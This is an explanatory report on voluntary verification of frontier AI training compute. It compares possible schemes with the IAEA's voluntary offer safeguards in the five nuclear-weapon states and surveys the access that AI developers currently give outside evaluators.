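# Voluntary verification of frontier AI training compute and its coverage of sensitive facilities

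## What is checked, and in what sense a scheme is voluntary

Verification of AI training compute means that an outside party checks what a state or company declares about the computing it uses to build large AI models. In a voluntary scheme, the state or company decides whether to admit that party, which sites to open, and for how long. The closest working precedent is in nuclear energy, where the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have opened some civilian sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require them to.

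Interest in verification comes mostly from proposals for international agreements on AI. Whether states will sign such agreements can depend on what *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls verifiability, the extent to which each state can tell whether the others are complying. Diplomacy has not yet reached that stage. In November 2026 the United States and China planned to discuss how to warn each other about AI safety problems and share test methods, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and an emergency channel for serious incidents was not yet operating. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries on verification.

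In this report, the host is the state or company whose sites and computing are open to checking. A government can also act as host for private companies on its territory. The verifier is the outside party that does the checking, which may be an international body, another state, or an independent evaluator. The verifier's work ends with a finding and does not include responding to a violation.

### Training compute

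A large AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. The developer trains the model by processing huge amounts of data on specialised chips and adjusting the weights a little at each step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

The two are connected by a simple product:

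training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that peak achieved × running time in seconds

For example, a training run on 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and achieve 40 percent of it would use roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). That is about three times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) explains, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and is therefore subject to extra duties, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A verifier who knows only the number of chips and their peak speed can calculate the most computation the site could have done in 90 days, here about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but not how much it did.

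A frontier training run is one near the largest scale yet attempted, and that scale keeps growing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that training compute has doubled about every six months over the past decade. The Board gives several reasons for choosing to verify compute. Frontier training requires it, and it can be measured. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that must be made, shipped, housed and powered. Few firms can make them, and one company, TSMC, manufactures around 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

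*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes advanced models as the product of data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips. Smaller runs near the frontier still require industrial-scale resources. In November 2026 Financial Express (*Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*) reported an estimate by the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs that two recent Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each needed thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two to three months. The group put the cost of some of the clusters involved at $200 million to $300 million. Power demand is another sign of a large site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that a site with about 10,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 type draws some 10 megawatts, and that satellites can reliably find data centres above that size.

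Training compute does not measure how dangerous a model is. Better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same number of operations, so a run that stays under a limit today may produce what the limit was meant to prevent. Some gains in ability also come from using more compute when a model is in use, without a new training run. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) defends verifying training compute in the near term on the narrower grounds that a large run is a visible industrial event that leaves evidence before the model is finished.

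### What a verifier could ask

A verifier might want to know where the chips are, what they ran, and how large a particular run was. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) makes similar distinctions for exported chips and adds the question of who is using them.

Location is the easiest of these to check by ordinary means. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that this could start immediately if the host allowed access. They also discuss location-reporting chips, whose positions a verifier would estimate from the time signals take to travel between each chip and servers around the world. This method requires no visit, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its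 position.

Finding out what the chips ran is harder. Companies that rent out computing hold billing records and basic technical data, which Heim and colleagues think would probably be enough to recognise the training of a frontier model and estimate the compute used. These records would not show what kind of data went into the model or whether the developer ran a promised safety test, so the provider would need access to the customer's code and data to check either. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs under cooperative conditions, but researchers have not systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. Electricity readings are even less specific, since climate simulation and financial modelling can also keep a large cluster busy for weeks.

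The size of a run follows from the other two answers if the verifier can trust them. One way to test them is recomputation, in which the verifier repeats a sample of the declared work on trusted machines and compares the result with the host's record. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and that a host trying to evade a limit would have good reason to split a run this way. A verifier at one of those sites would see a modest workload.

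### Publishing, declaring, checking and proving completeness

Discussions of AI transparency often run together four acts that give very different degrees of assurance. Imagine a company with five large data centres.

A company can publish information, as AI developers already do in system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, risks and test results. The company chooses the contents, and no particular party has a right to more. Publication can expose more than the publisher intended. Unemployment Labs worked from model weights that Chinese developers had released for anyone to download. It recovered traces of the random numbers from which training had started, then searched for the hardware that would reproduce them, and inferred which chips the developers had used. The method gave the right answer for each of 24 other models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. No host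 had to agree to this check, but it depends on the release of the weights, and inferring the type of chip does not locate the data centre or reveal what else ran there.

The company can also give a verifier a declaration, a formal statement of its sites, chips and training runs that the verifier can check. A declaration need not be public. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sketches a confidential inventory of chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. She rates the inventory's feasibility as low for now, because no authority exists to receive it, and that of informal voluntary reporting by companies as medium. States could also exchange declarations without any inspection. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that rival powers tell each other where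 their major AI data centres are, partly as groundwork for later verification.

Most current rules rely on the host's declaration without checking it. Ansari finds that the compute rules of the European Union and the United States (the American ones since revoked) and the voluntary British arrangement all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of confirming them. Checking a declaration means comparing it with evidence that the host does not fully control, such as what the verifier's staff find when they inspect the site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a check can fail in two ways. The host may have lied about what it ran, or it may have declared honestly and broken the rule anyway, hoping that nobody would notice.

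Suppose the verifier inspects three of the company's five declared data centres and finds every entry correct. It has learned nothing about the other two, or about a sixth that the company never mentioned. To prove that the declaration is complete, the verifier would have to rule out both undeclared sites and undeclared runs at the declared ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes attaching monitoring devices to the chips in selected data centres, and acknowledges that records from those centres cannot show activity elsewhere.

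Public data give some idea of the gap's size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had identified facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, so a state with inspectors and intelligence agencies would do better. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but a verifier who knows a chip's owner still has to find the building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Compute accounting is the proposal to close this gap by explaining the use of all large-scale AI computing in a territory.

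### Three senses of "voluntary"

"Voluntary" can mean that the host chooses whether to join a scheme, which sites the scheme covers, or when to leave. In practice, a scheme may be voluntary in one of these senses but not in another.

A scheme can be voluntary to join even if theduty behind it is mandatory. For example, developers can decline to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, which binds developers whether or not they sign.

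A host may be free to decide which sites a scheme covers even where reporting is compulsory. Under the nuclear voluntary offer agreements, the state draws up the eligible list, which contains the sites the verifier may select from. Krawec notes that the agreement still creates a formal obligation to report certain material and technology to the IAEA.

Suppose a company signs a contract that opens one data centre to an independent evaluator for two years. The company was free to refuse and to choose the site, but once it has signed, it cannot shut the evaluator out before the two years are up without breaking the contract. If the contract let the company withdraw the site at a day's notice, then joining, choosing the site and leaving would all be voluntary, but the evaluator would have to plan on losing access when it mattered most.

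A scheme can also be voluntary for governments but mandatory for companies. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China freely accept monitoring of large training runs, then bind their laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators by national law. Verification can be extensive even when states join by choice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) says that AI treaties could require verification of nationwide inventories of items with both civilian and military uses.

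### What makes a site sensitive

A sensitive facility is a site that the host keeps closed or restricted for national security or commercial secrecy. The obvious reason is military or intelligence work, but according to Daley, a cluster used for military programmes and intelligence analysis may also serve commercial products and permitted research. A monitor who asked only about the size of a training run could still learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie.

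Model weights are sensitive because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. For this reason, Baker and colleagues distinguish declarations of ownership, which cover clusters and data centres, from declarations of use, which in their framework would include weights, data and training code. They consider declarations of ownership much less sensitive. They acknowledge that an adversary could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more cautious and warns that even basic facts about location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information.

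Chip and network designs are commercially sensitive. How a laboratory connects thousands of chips and keeps them busy is part of its advantage over competitors, and an engineer walking through the hall may recognise some of the design. Customer data is also sensitive, because a cloud company's machines hold the files of firms and individuals who never agreed to an inspection. Privacy law may restrict what the company can show inspectors.

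People disagree about how to proceed when such sites stay closed. Some would start with civilian sites that hosts are willing to open, so that both sides gain experience before anyone asks for more. Others would accept only complete accounting because, as Koopmanschap and Barten put it, any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. A third group would keep foreign inspectors out altogether, because a rival could use the access to spy as well as to check compliance.

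## How the nuclear voluntary offers work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the accounting rules, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA carries out these checks only under the voluntary offer agreements.

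### Why the nuclear-weapon states made the offers

The offers began as a response to a commercial complaint. The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation describes the dispute in a history accompanying the text of the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. In 1967, during the negotiation of the NPT, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to a rule that would send inspectors only to plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. They feared that inspections would disrupt their reactors and fuel factories and expose their trade secrets to IAEA staff, while American and British competitors operated without inspections. Negotiators tried and failed to write a safeguards duty for the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty. By the end of the year, the dispute had become a serious obstacle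 to the treaty's acceptance by the major industrial countries.

On 2 December 1967 President Johnson announced that the United States would let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The United Kingdom made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed how much the offers mattered to them, and according to the State Department's history, the two announcements helped win over key industrialised countries.

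The preamble to the American agreement describes the offer as a way to show non-nuclear states that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. It adds that the agreement's purpose therefore differs from that of the agreements with non-nuclear states. Inspectors in a Japanese fuel plant look for evidence that Japan is secretly diverting material to a bomb. Looking for such evidence in an American plant has little point, because the United States openly possesses nuclear weapons and may lawfully make more.

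The offer was meant to make the burden of inspection equal between the United States and non-nuclear states. The United States and the IAEA therefore agreed in Article 3(c) that inspectors would use the same procedures at American sites as at similar sites in those states.

### How a site gets onto the list and into the inspectors' hands

The United States and the IAEA signed their safeguards agreement on 18 November 1977. The Senate gave unanimous consent in July 1980, and the agreement entered into force on 9 December 1980. The IAEA published it as information circular INFCIRC/288, and the Federation of American Scientists hosts a copy. In Article 1(a), the United States agrees to permit safeguards on nuclear material in all facilities on its territory except those associated with activities of direct national security significance. Article 2(a) gives the IAEA the right to apply these safeguards.

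Neither article defines "direct national security significance", and the United States alone decides which facilities the phrase covers. The wording excludes facilities associated with activities of such significance, so a mostly civilian plant may stay off the list if it also serves a military programme. Similar wording could exclude a computing cluster of the kind Daley describes, which runs commercial products alongside intelligence analysis.

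Under Article 1(b), the United States gives the IAEA an eligible list of the facilities that pass this test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US commercial nuclear plants, describes how officials compile the list in *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, last updated in December 2020. When a company applies for a licence to build a plant, the NRC nominates the plant for the list. Federal agencies then assess whether it has direct national security significance. If they find none, the State Department sends the updated list to Congress, and then to the IAEA if Congress does not object. Updates can be slow. The update for 2019 was still awaiting approval in December 2020, according to the NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

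The IAEA then chooses sites from the list under Article 2(b). The United States has some influence over the choice but cannot make it. The IAEA must take account of the US government's duty to treat similar companies alike, and before each selection the two sides discuss whether the site would serve the IAEA's purpose. The IAEA can also decline to select a listed site.

A selected site can fall under full safeguards, which include regular inspections, or under a lighter regime set out in a protocol to the agreement. Under the lighter regime, the operator supplies design information, keeps accounts and sends reports, and IAEA staff may visit to verify the design. The protocol came out of a compromise. Australia and several other non-nuclear states wanted every eligible American site to bear at least some of the burden, but the IAEA feared that reports from every site would overwhelm its staff.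 The negotiators therefore let the IAEA decide how many sites had to report.

### What happens at a selected site

Once the IAEA selects a plant, the United States must first describe it, submitting design information within 45 days. The operator and the NRC prepare this information together by filling in a questionnaire about the building and the flow of material through it, leaving out anything classified. Federal agencies consider case by case how to provide commercial secrets that the IAEA needs. If a drawing is especially sensitive, the United States can ask the IAEA to examine it on American premises so that no copy leaves the country, but the drawing must remain available for inspectors to examine again.

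Next comes a statement of how much nuclear material the site holds, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the IAEA made its selection. From then on the operator reports changes in that stock through a national database. These reports are the basis of material accountancy, which the agreement treats as the most important safeguards measure, with seals and cameras as a supplement. The method resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. For each area of the plant, the inspectors calculate:

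material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock as measured

Suppose a fuel plant starts the period with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 400 and ships 380. Its books should show 1,020 kilograms. If the inspectors measure 1,018, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Whether this matters depends on the accuracy of the scales and instruments. The gap would be no reason to think that anything was missing if the combined measurement error were 3 kilograms either way, but it would need explaining if the error were half a kilogram. The IAEA's technical conclusion for each area therefore consists of the amount unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy.

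In a state without nuclear weapons, an unexplained loss of nuclear material could point to a secret weapons programme. The American agreement aims more narrowly to detect in good time the removal of significant quantities of material "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Since those terms let the United States remove material after giving notice, the inspectors are in effect checking that it gave notice.

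For sites under full safeguards, the IAEA proposes an inspection plan similar to those it uses at comparable plants elsewhere. It discusses the plan with the government and the operator, who also settle where to put the inspectors' office and equipment. Meanwhile, inspections begin under temporary arrangements. Once the plan has passed its tests, the two sides sign a "facility attachment" that sets out the details for that site.

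The IAEA announces inspections in advance, unless the plan for the site provides otherwise, and names the inspectors. The United States must consent to each inspector's appointment. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the IAEA's Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency's work. At NRC-licensed sites, an NRC employee accompanies the inspectors. They examine records, verify stocks, check the operator's instruments, take their own measurements and sometimes collect samples for laboratory analysis, according to the NRC's FAQ page *IAEA Safeguards*. The government can shield any activity, component or process that it considers sensitive, but the operator must then make a reasonable effort to let the inspectors collect the necessary data another way.

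The agreement also bars the IAEA from sharing information from American sites with any state, organisation or person, except for what its Board and relevant staff need for their duties. The IAEA may publish summary figures on the material under safeguards only if the Board decides to and the United States consents. Other governments, which the United States made the offer to reassure, therefore have to take the IAEA's word for the results.

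### Taking sites and material out again

The agreement allows the United States to end safeguards at a site by taking it off the list, or to leave the site on the list and move the material elsewhere.

The United States may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate" under Article 1(b), and may do so at any time under Article 34. Before removing a facility that the IAEA has selected, it must notify the agency of the removal date and the quantity and composition of the nuclear material inside. Safeguards on that material end on the date in the notice. Article 34 sets no minimum notice period and allows removal without advance notice in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

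The State Department's history describes this right as limited to facilities that become associated with activities of direct national security significance. The agreement's text contains no such condition, and in at least one case the United States removed a site for an unrelated reason. In July 1983 it listed a gas centrifuge plant for enriching uranium at Portsmouth, Ohio, and the IAEA selected the plant that August. Inspectors worked there for two years under arrangements that included a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. The Department of Energy cancelled the centrifuge project in June 1985. Its staff took the nuclear material away in July, and the government then removed the plant from the list because there was nothing left to safeguard.

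Article 1(c) also gives the United States the right to withdraw material from a site that remains on the list. Under Article 12, it must give advance notice if the material is going from a selected site to an American destination that is not on the list. Safeguards on the material end when it is withdrawn, and the agreement places no limit on its later use, including use in weapons.

The 1977 agreement slightly limits how far safeguards in the United States can shrink. While in force, it suspends earlier agreements under which the IAEA safeguarded particular material on American soil, but the two parties must keep at least an equivalent amount and composition of material under safeguards. This requirement seems to have had modest effects in practice. In August 1981 the IAEA met an older obligation covering two kilograms of plutonium by selecting a closed government research reactor where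 plutonium was stored.

Leaving the agreement is slower than removing a site. The agreement lasts as long as the United States is a party to the NPT, but if one side asks for changes to keep it serving its original purpose and the two cannot agree on them, either may terminate it on six months' notice. The Board of Governors can demand that the United States correct a breach and can report a continuing one, but a removal or withdrawal that follows the notice rules is not a breach.

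### The American selection record

When the agreement took effect in December 1980, the United States submitted a list of more than 200 facilities, including NRC-licensed plants and Department of Energy sites that needed no licence. In early 1981 the IAEA chose two operating power reactors and one commercial fuel factory for full safeguards. About a year later it put two more fuel factories under the reporting protocol.

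Until 1988 the IAEA moved roughly every two years to a different fuel factory and two different reactors. By the end of 1984 every commercial factory making fuel for American power reactors had come under either full safeguards or the protocol. Rotation helped share the burden among competing firms and gave the IAEA some experience of many plants, but it meant the agency did not have continuous knowledge of any of them.

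After the Cold War the United States found a second use for the agreement. In September 1993 President Clinton announced that the country would place nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards, so that other countries could see that the material was not going back into weapons. As a result, safeguards were applied to highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, both of which are part of the weapons complex. A government that keeps military activities out of a scheme can therefore still volunteer some material from a military site when it wants to demonstrate something to other countries.

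*IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a conference abstract from Oak Ridge National Laboratory dating from about 2016, reports more than 700 inspections since 1981 at about 20 of the approximately 300 facilities then eligible. That averages about 20 inspections a year and covers about one in fifteen eligible facilities.

The NRC's figures from December 2020 are similar. The list held close to 300 facilities, and the IAEA had inspected about 20 over the life of the agreement, 12 of them licensed by the NRC. Only one was still under inspection, the K-Area Material Storage vault at the Department of Energy's Savannah River site in South Carolina. Three fuel factories and a centrifuge enrichment plant in New Mexico were sending accounting reports under the protocol. The IAEA was therefore applying some form of safeguards to five sites, about 1.7 percent of those eligible. It had not selected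 any NRC-licensed plant for inspection since 2010.

| | Eligible sites | Inspected since 1981 | Under inspection at the time | Reporting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1980 | More than 200 | – | None yet | None yet |
| About 2016 | About 300 | About 20 | 1 | 4 |
| December 2020 | Close to 300 | About 20 | 1 | 4 |

### Why the IAEA selects so few sites

The IAEA's restraint dates from an argument about money in 1970 and 1971, when nearly 50 governments were working out safeguards for the new treaty in a committee of the IAEA's Board. They recognised that the American and British offers would make as many facilities eligible for inspection as all the non-nuclear states had between them. Inspecting every facility on offer would have required the IAEA to double its safeguards budget and spend half of its effort on two countries that already had nuclear weapons.

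Australia led a group of non-nuclear states in proposing a cheaper way to reach the same goal. The IAEA would fully inspect only those American and British plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany, which had been among the governments most worried about unequal treatment, endorsed the idea. It was evidently enough for them that the plants competing most directly with their own would also have inspectors. When the American agreement came before the Board in September 1976, the Director General said the IAEA would follow these criteria. The agreement's preamble also limits spending to what the agreement's purpose requires.

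The criteria have since broadened. According to the NRC, the IAEA typically selects a plant because it takes part in international trade, because work there would strengthen the IAEA's safeguards in other countries, or because the American government has asked for safeguards to support a non-proliferation goal. Accounting reports alone can also help the IAEA, which can use an American plant's record of a shipment abroad to check the recipient's records.

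The IAEA does not give the other four nuclear-weapon states much more attention. According to a summary of the IAEA's 2024 statement by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), a research body, the statement covered ten selected facilities across all five states, the same number as the year before. The IAEA carried out verification at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide in 2024, so these ten made up less than 1 percent of the total.

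The IAEA is still short of money and staff. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by about 25 percent between 2015 and 2025, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a report on the agency's latest statement in the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad. The number of facilities and other locations that require verification rose by about 10 percent. Inspectors sent to American reactors are not available to check for weapons programmes in countries not known to have them.

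An AI verifier could not adopt this selection policy without changing its aim. A sample of a few commercially important plants was enough to show that American firms bore a comparable burden, but compute accounting is meant to establish whether the whole country has stayed under a limit, and such a sample cannot show that.

### The British, French, Russian and Chinese agreements

The five agreements differ mainly in which nuclear facilities they cover by default. The United States and the United Kingdom offered all their nuclear facilities except those they excluded for national security reasons. France, the Soviet Union and China offered only the facilities they chose to designate. France and China concluded their agreements before they joined the NPT in 1992, so they were not honouring a promise made during its negotiation.

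| State | Agreement in force | Scope | Exclusions | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1978 (INFCIRC/263); new agreement since the end of 2020 (INFCIRC/951) | Nuclear material in facilities, or parts of them, throughout the country | For national security reasons only | The state may withdraw material for national security reasons, with notice |
| France | 1981 (INFCIRC/290) | Material that France designates in facilities or parts of them | Whatever France does not designate | Permitted under the agreement's terms |
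| Russia (signed by the Soviet Union) | 1985 (INFCIRC/327) | Material in peaceful facilities that the state designates | Whatever the state does not designate | Permitted under the agreement's terms |
| China | 1989 (INFCIRC/369) | Material in peaceful facilities that China designates | Whatever China does not designate | Permitted under the agreement's terms |

The difference affects what an outsider can infer from a missing site. If a British civilian site is absent, the government either has a national security reason or has broken its promise. A Chinese site may be absent because it is military, because its operator objected, or because nobody in Beijing saw a benefit in opening it. Similarly, in an AI agreement, a host that lists sites one by one would never have to justify an omission, whereas a host that starts with all its data centres would have to assign each excluded site to a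 category, even if it gave no details. The contrast is smaller in practice, because the IAEA inspects so few of the sites that any of the five states have opened.

The original British agreement was between the United Kingdom, the IAEA and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which runs its own inspections of civilian nuclear material in its member states. When the United Kingdom left Euratom, it needed a new agreement with the IAEA and a national body to do Euratom's accounting work. It signed a new voluntary offer agreement in June 2018, which took effect at the end of the Brexit transition period on 31 December 2020. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British nuclear regulator, now runs the national system. The new agreement kept essentially the same scope and national security exclusion.

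The United Kingdom discloses more about withdrawals than its agreement requires. In its Strategic Defence Review of 1998, the government promised to withdraw only small quantities of material unsuitable for nuclear explosives and to publish the details. The regulator has since published regular accounts of withdrawals. This is national policy, so a later government could reverse it without amending the agreement. While the policy lasts, outsiders can see how often the government withdraws material and what kind, but they still rely on the government's own account of its reasons.

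### The Additional Protocol and its exclusion

Material accountancy covers only the material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a country's safeguards agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. A state reports on activities such as the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and inspectors can visit at short notice and take environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces for traces of uranium. All five nuclear-weapon states have such a protocol in force.

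The United States signed its protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in January 2009. It accepted the standard text that the IAEA had drawn up for non-nuclear states, but added an exclusion. Under Article 1(b), the United States need not apply the protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to locations or information associated with them. Johnson used the same phrase in 1967, but the protocol's exclusion is broader than the one for the eligible list because it also covers information. The United States can leave an item out of its declarations as well as refuse a visit.

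Article 1(c) also gives the United States the right to use managed access in connection with the same activities. Under managed access, inspectors enter, but the host may cover equipment, fix their route or restrict their instruments. If inspectors asked to take samples in a workshop that shares a building with a weapons laboratory, the United States would decide whether to refuse under the exclusion or to let them in by one door, screen off the laboratory and allow samples from agreed surfaces.

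The standard text also allows managed access in every other country, to protect commercial secrets, safety, or information that would help someone build a weapon. The host there may not use it to block the work inspectors need to do to give credible assurance that the location holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The protocols of non-nuclear states contain no outright national security exclusion. If officials in one of those states turn inspectors away, the IAEA can take the unanswered question to its Board. When the United States refuses access under Article 1(b), it is exercising a treaty right, and the IAEA cannot independently check whether the location had national security significance.

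The protocol also adds to the duties of operators of the few plants the IAEA selects under the older agreement. They must report information about the whole site on the protocol's forms, and the IAEA may ask to visit to clarify or verify that information.

### What the IAEA concludes about the five

Every year the IAEA publishes a Safeguards Statement with its conclusions for each group of states. For 2024, it concluded that in the five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), the nuclear material under safeguards in "selected facilities" had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards in a way that the agreements allow. The latest statement covers 2025 and was published in June 2026, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026). Its conclusion for the five states was the same as for 2024, Sada El-Balad reported in Arabic.

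This sentence covers only the selected facilities, of which there were ten in 2024, and not the other eligible sites, the excluded ones or any that the state has never mentioned. Its second half also allows for material that is no longer in peaceful use. If a state gave proper notice, removed a tonne of plutonium from a selected store and made warheads with it, the IAEA could truthfully publish the same sentence the following year.

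The IAEA can go much further for a state without nuclear weapons. It can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in the country. The state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol, which helps the IAEA look for undeclared material. The IAEA must also have evaluated the country as a whole and found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material and activities. The United Arab Emirates received the broader conclusion for 2025, for which the IAEA drew on the state's declarations and the agency's own inspections and analysis, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*. Japan has received the conclusion for every year since 2003.

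The IAEA does not draw the broader conclusion for most countries. In 2025, 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. It was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared in the other 63, so it could conclude only that their declared material had remained in peaceful activities. It reached the same limited conclusion for 32 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol.

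India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the NPT and have safeguards agreements that cover particular facilities and items. Even so, the IAEA's conclusion about them is firmer in one respect than its conclusion about the five nuclear-weapon states. For 2024, the IAEA found that the material, facilities and other items under safeguards in the three countries had remained in peaceful activities. Its conclusion about the five was that material had either remained in peaceful activities or been withdrawn from safeguards. Both conclusions cover only what is under safeguards.

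The statement for 2025 also shows how the IAEA treats a loss of access that no agreement provides for. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could not verify the material that Iran had declared at the affected facilities, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium. It drew no conclusion about that material and described the situation as a proliferation concern. Because Iran has a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA is still supposed to account for material its inspectors cannot see, whereas it stops accounting for material that a nuclear-weapon state withdraws with proper notice.

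## What AI companies have opened to outsiders so far

The leading American developers have given outsiders access mainly to their models. Staff at a US government centre test new models before release, and private evaluators have begun to work with developers' internal systems. Six companies also promised to hire external auditors in an accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. These arrangements are all voluntary, and the terms published so far cover what models can do and how well companies control them. They include no right to count chips, visit a data centre or add up a company's training compute. The IAEA has a list of civilian nuclear sites that it may inspect in the five nuclear-weapon states, but no international body has such a list for AI data centres.

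### Government testing before release

The oldest of these arrangements dates from 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The memoranda gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements that CAISI announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

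CAISI's staff run the tests, sometimes with evaluators from other parts of government. Developers frequently give them versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid learns little if it refuses to answer. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that had not yet been released.

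NIST's announcement contains nothing about chips, data centres or training compute. It only summarises the agreements, so the full texts could include a clause on any of these. But the stated purposes are evaluation, research and sharing information about capabilities, none of which requires such a clause. A tester can find out how well a model writes malicious software without knowing how many chips trained it or where they are.

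The agreements allow testing in classified environments. This lets officials test a model with secret material, but it does not give CAISI access to a company's own classified work, and NIST mentions no check on what developers do for military or intelligence customers. Secrecy is less of an obstacle here than in the nuclear agreements because CAISI's testers work for the government whose secrets are at stake, and a foreign verifier could not expect the same access.

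The findings go to officials and to the companies, which may use them to improve their products. Evaluators from different agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. NIST also expects the agreements to give the government a clear view of international AI competition. Rival governments would have little reason to treat a centre with that task as a neutral verifier.

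The centre's independence within the American government is also in question. Officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments and has no permanent director, according to a news aggregator's summary, HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. If that is right, the public now learns less from the testing than it did when the companies signed.

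NIST gives no duration for the agreements and no procedure for ending them. A developer that stopped supplying models would probably break no federal law, since the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes a bill introduced in July 2026 as the first federal mandate for access before release. The paper also describes a second voluntary channel, which President Trump created by executive order in June and which lets companies offer certain advanced models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release. The White House finalised the framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore could not check what the testers may see or how a company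 can leave.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Testers who receive a model shortly before release learn little about how the company made it. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to internal systems, and can follow a model while it is still in training. In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

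OpenAI has signed AI safety agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which quotes the company's announcement at length. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may see saved copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents. They may also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible.

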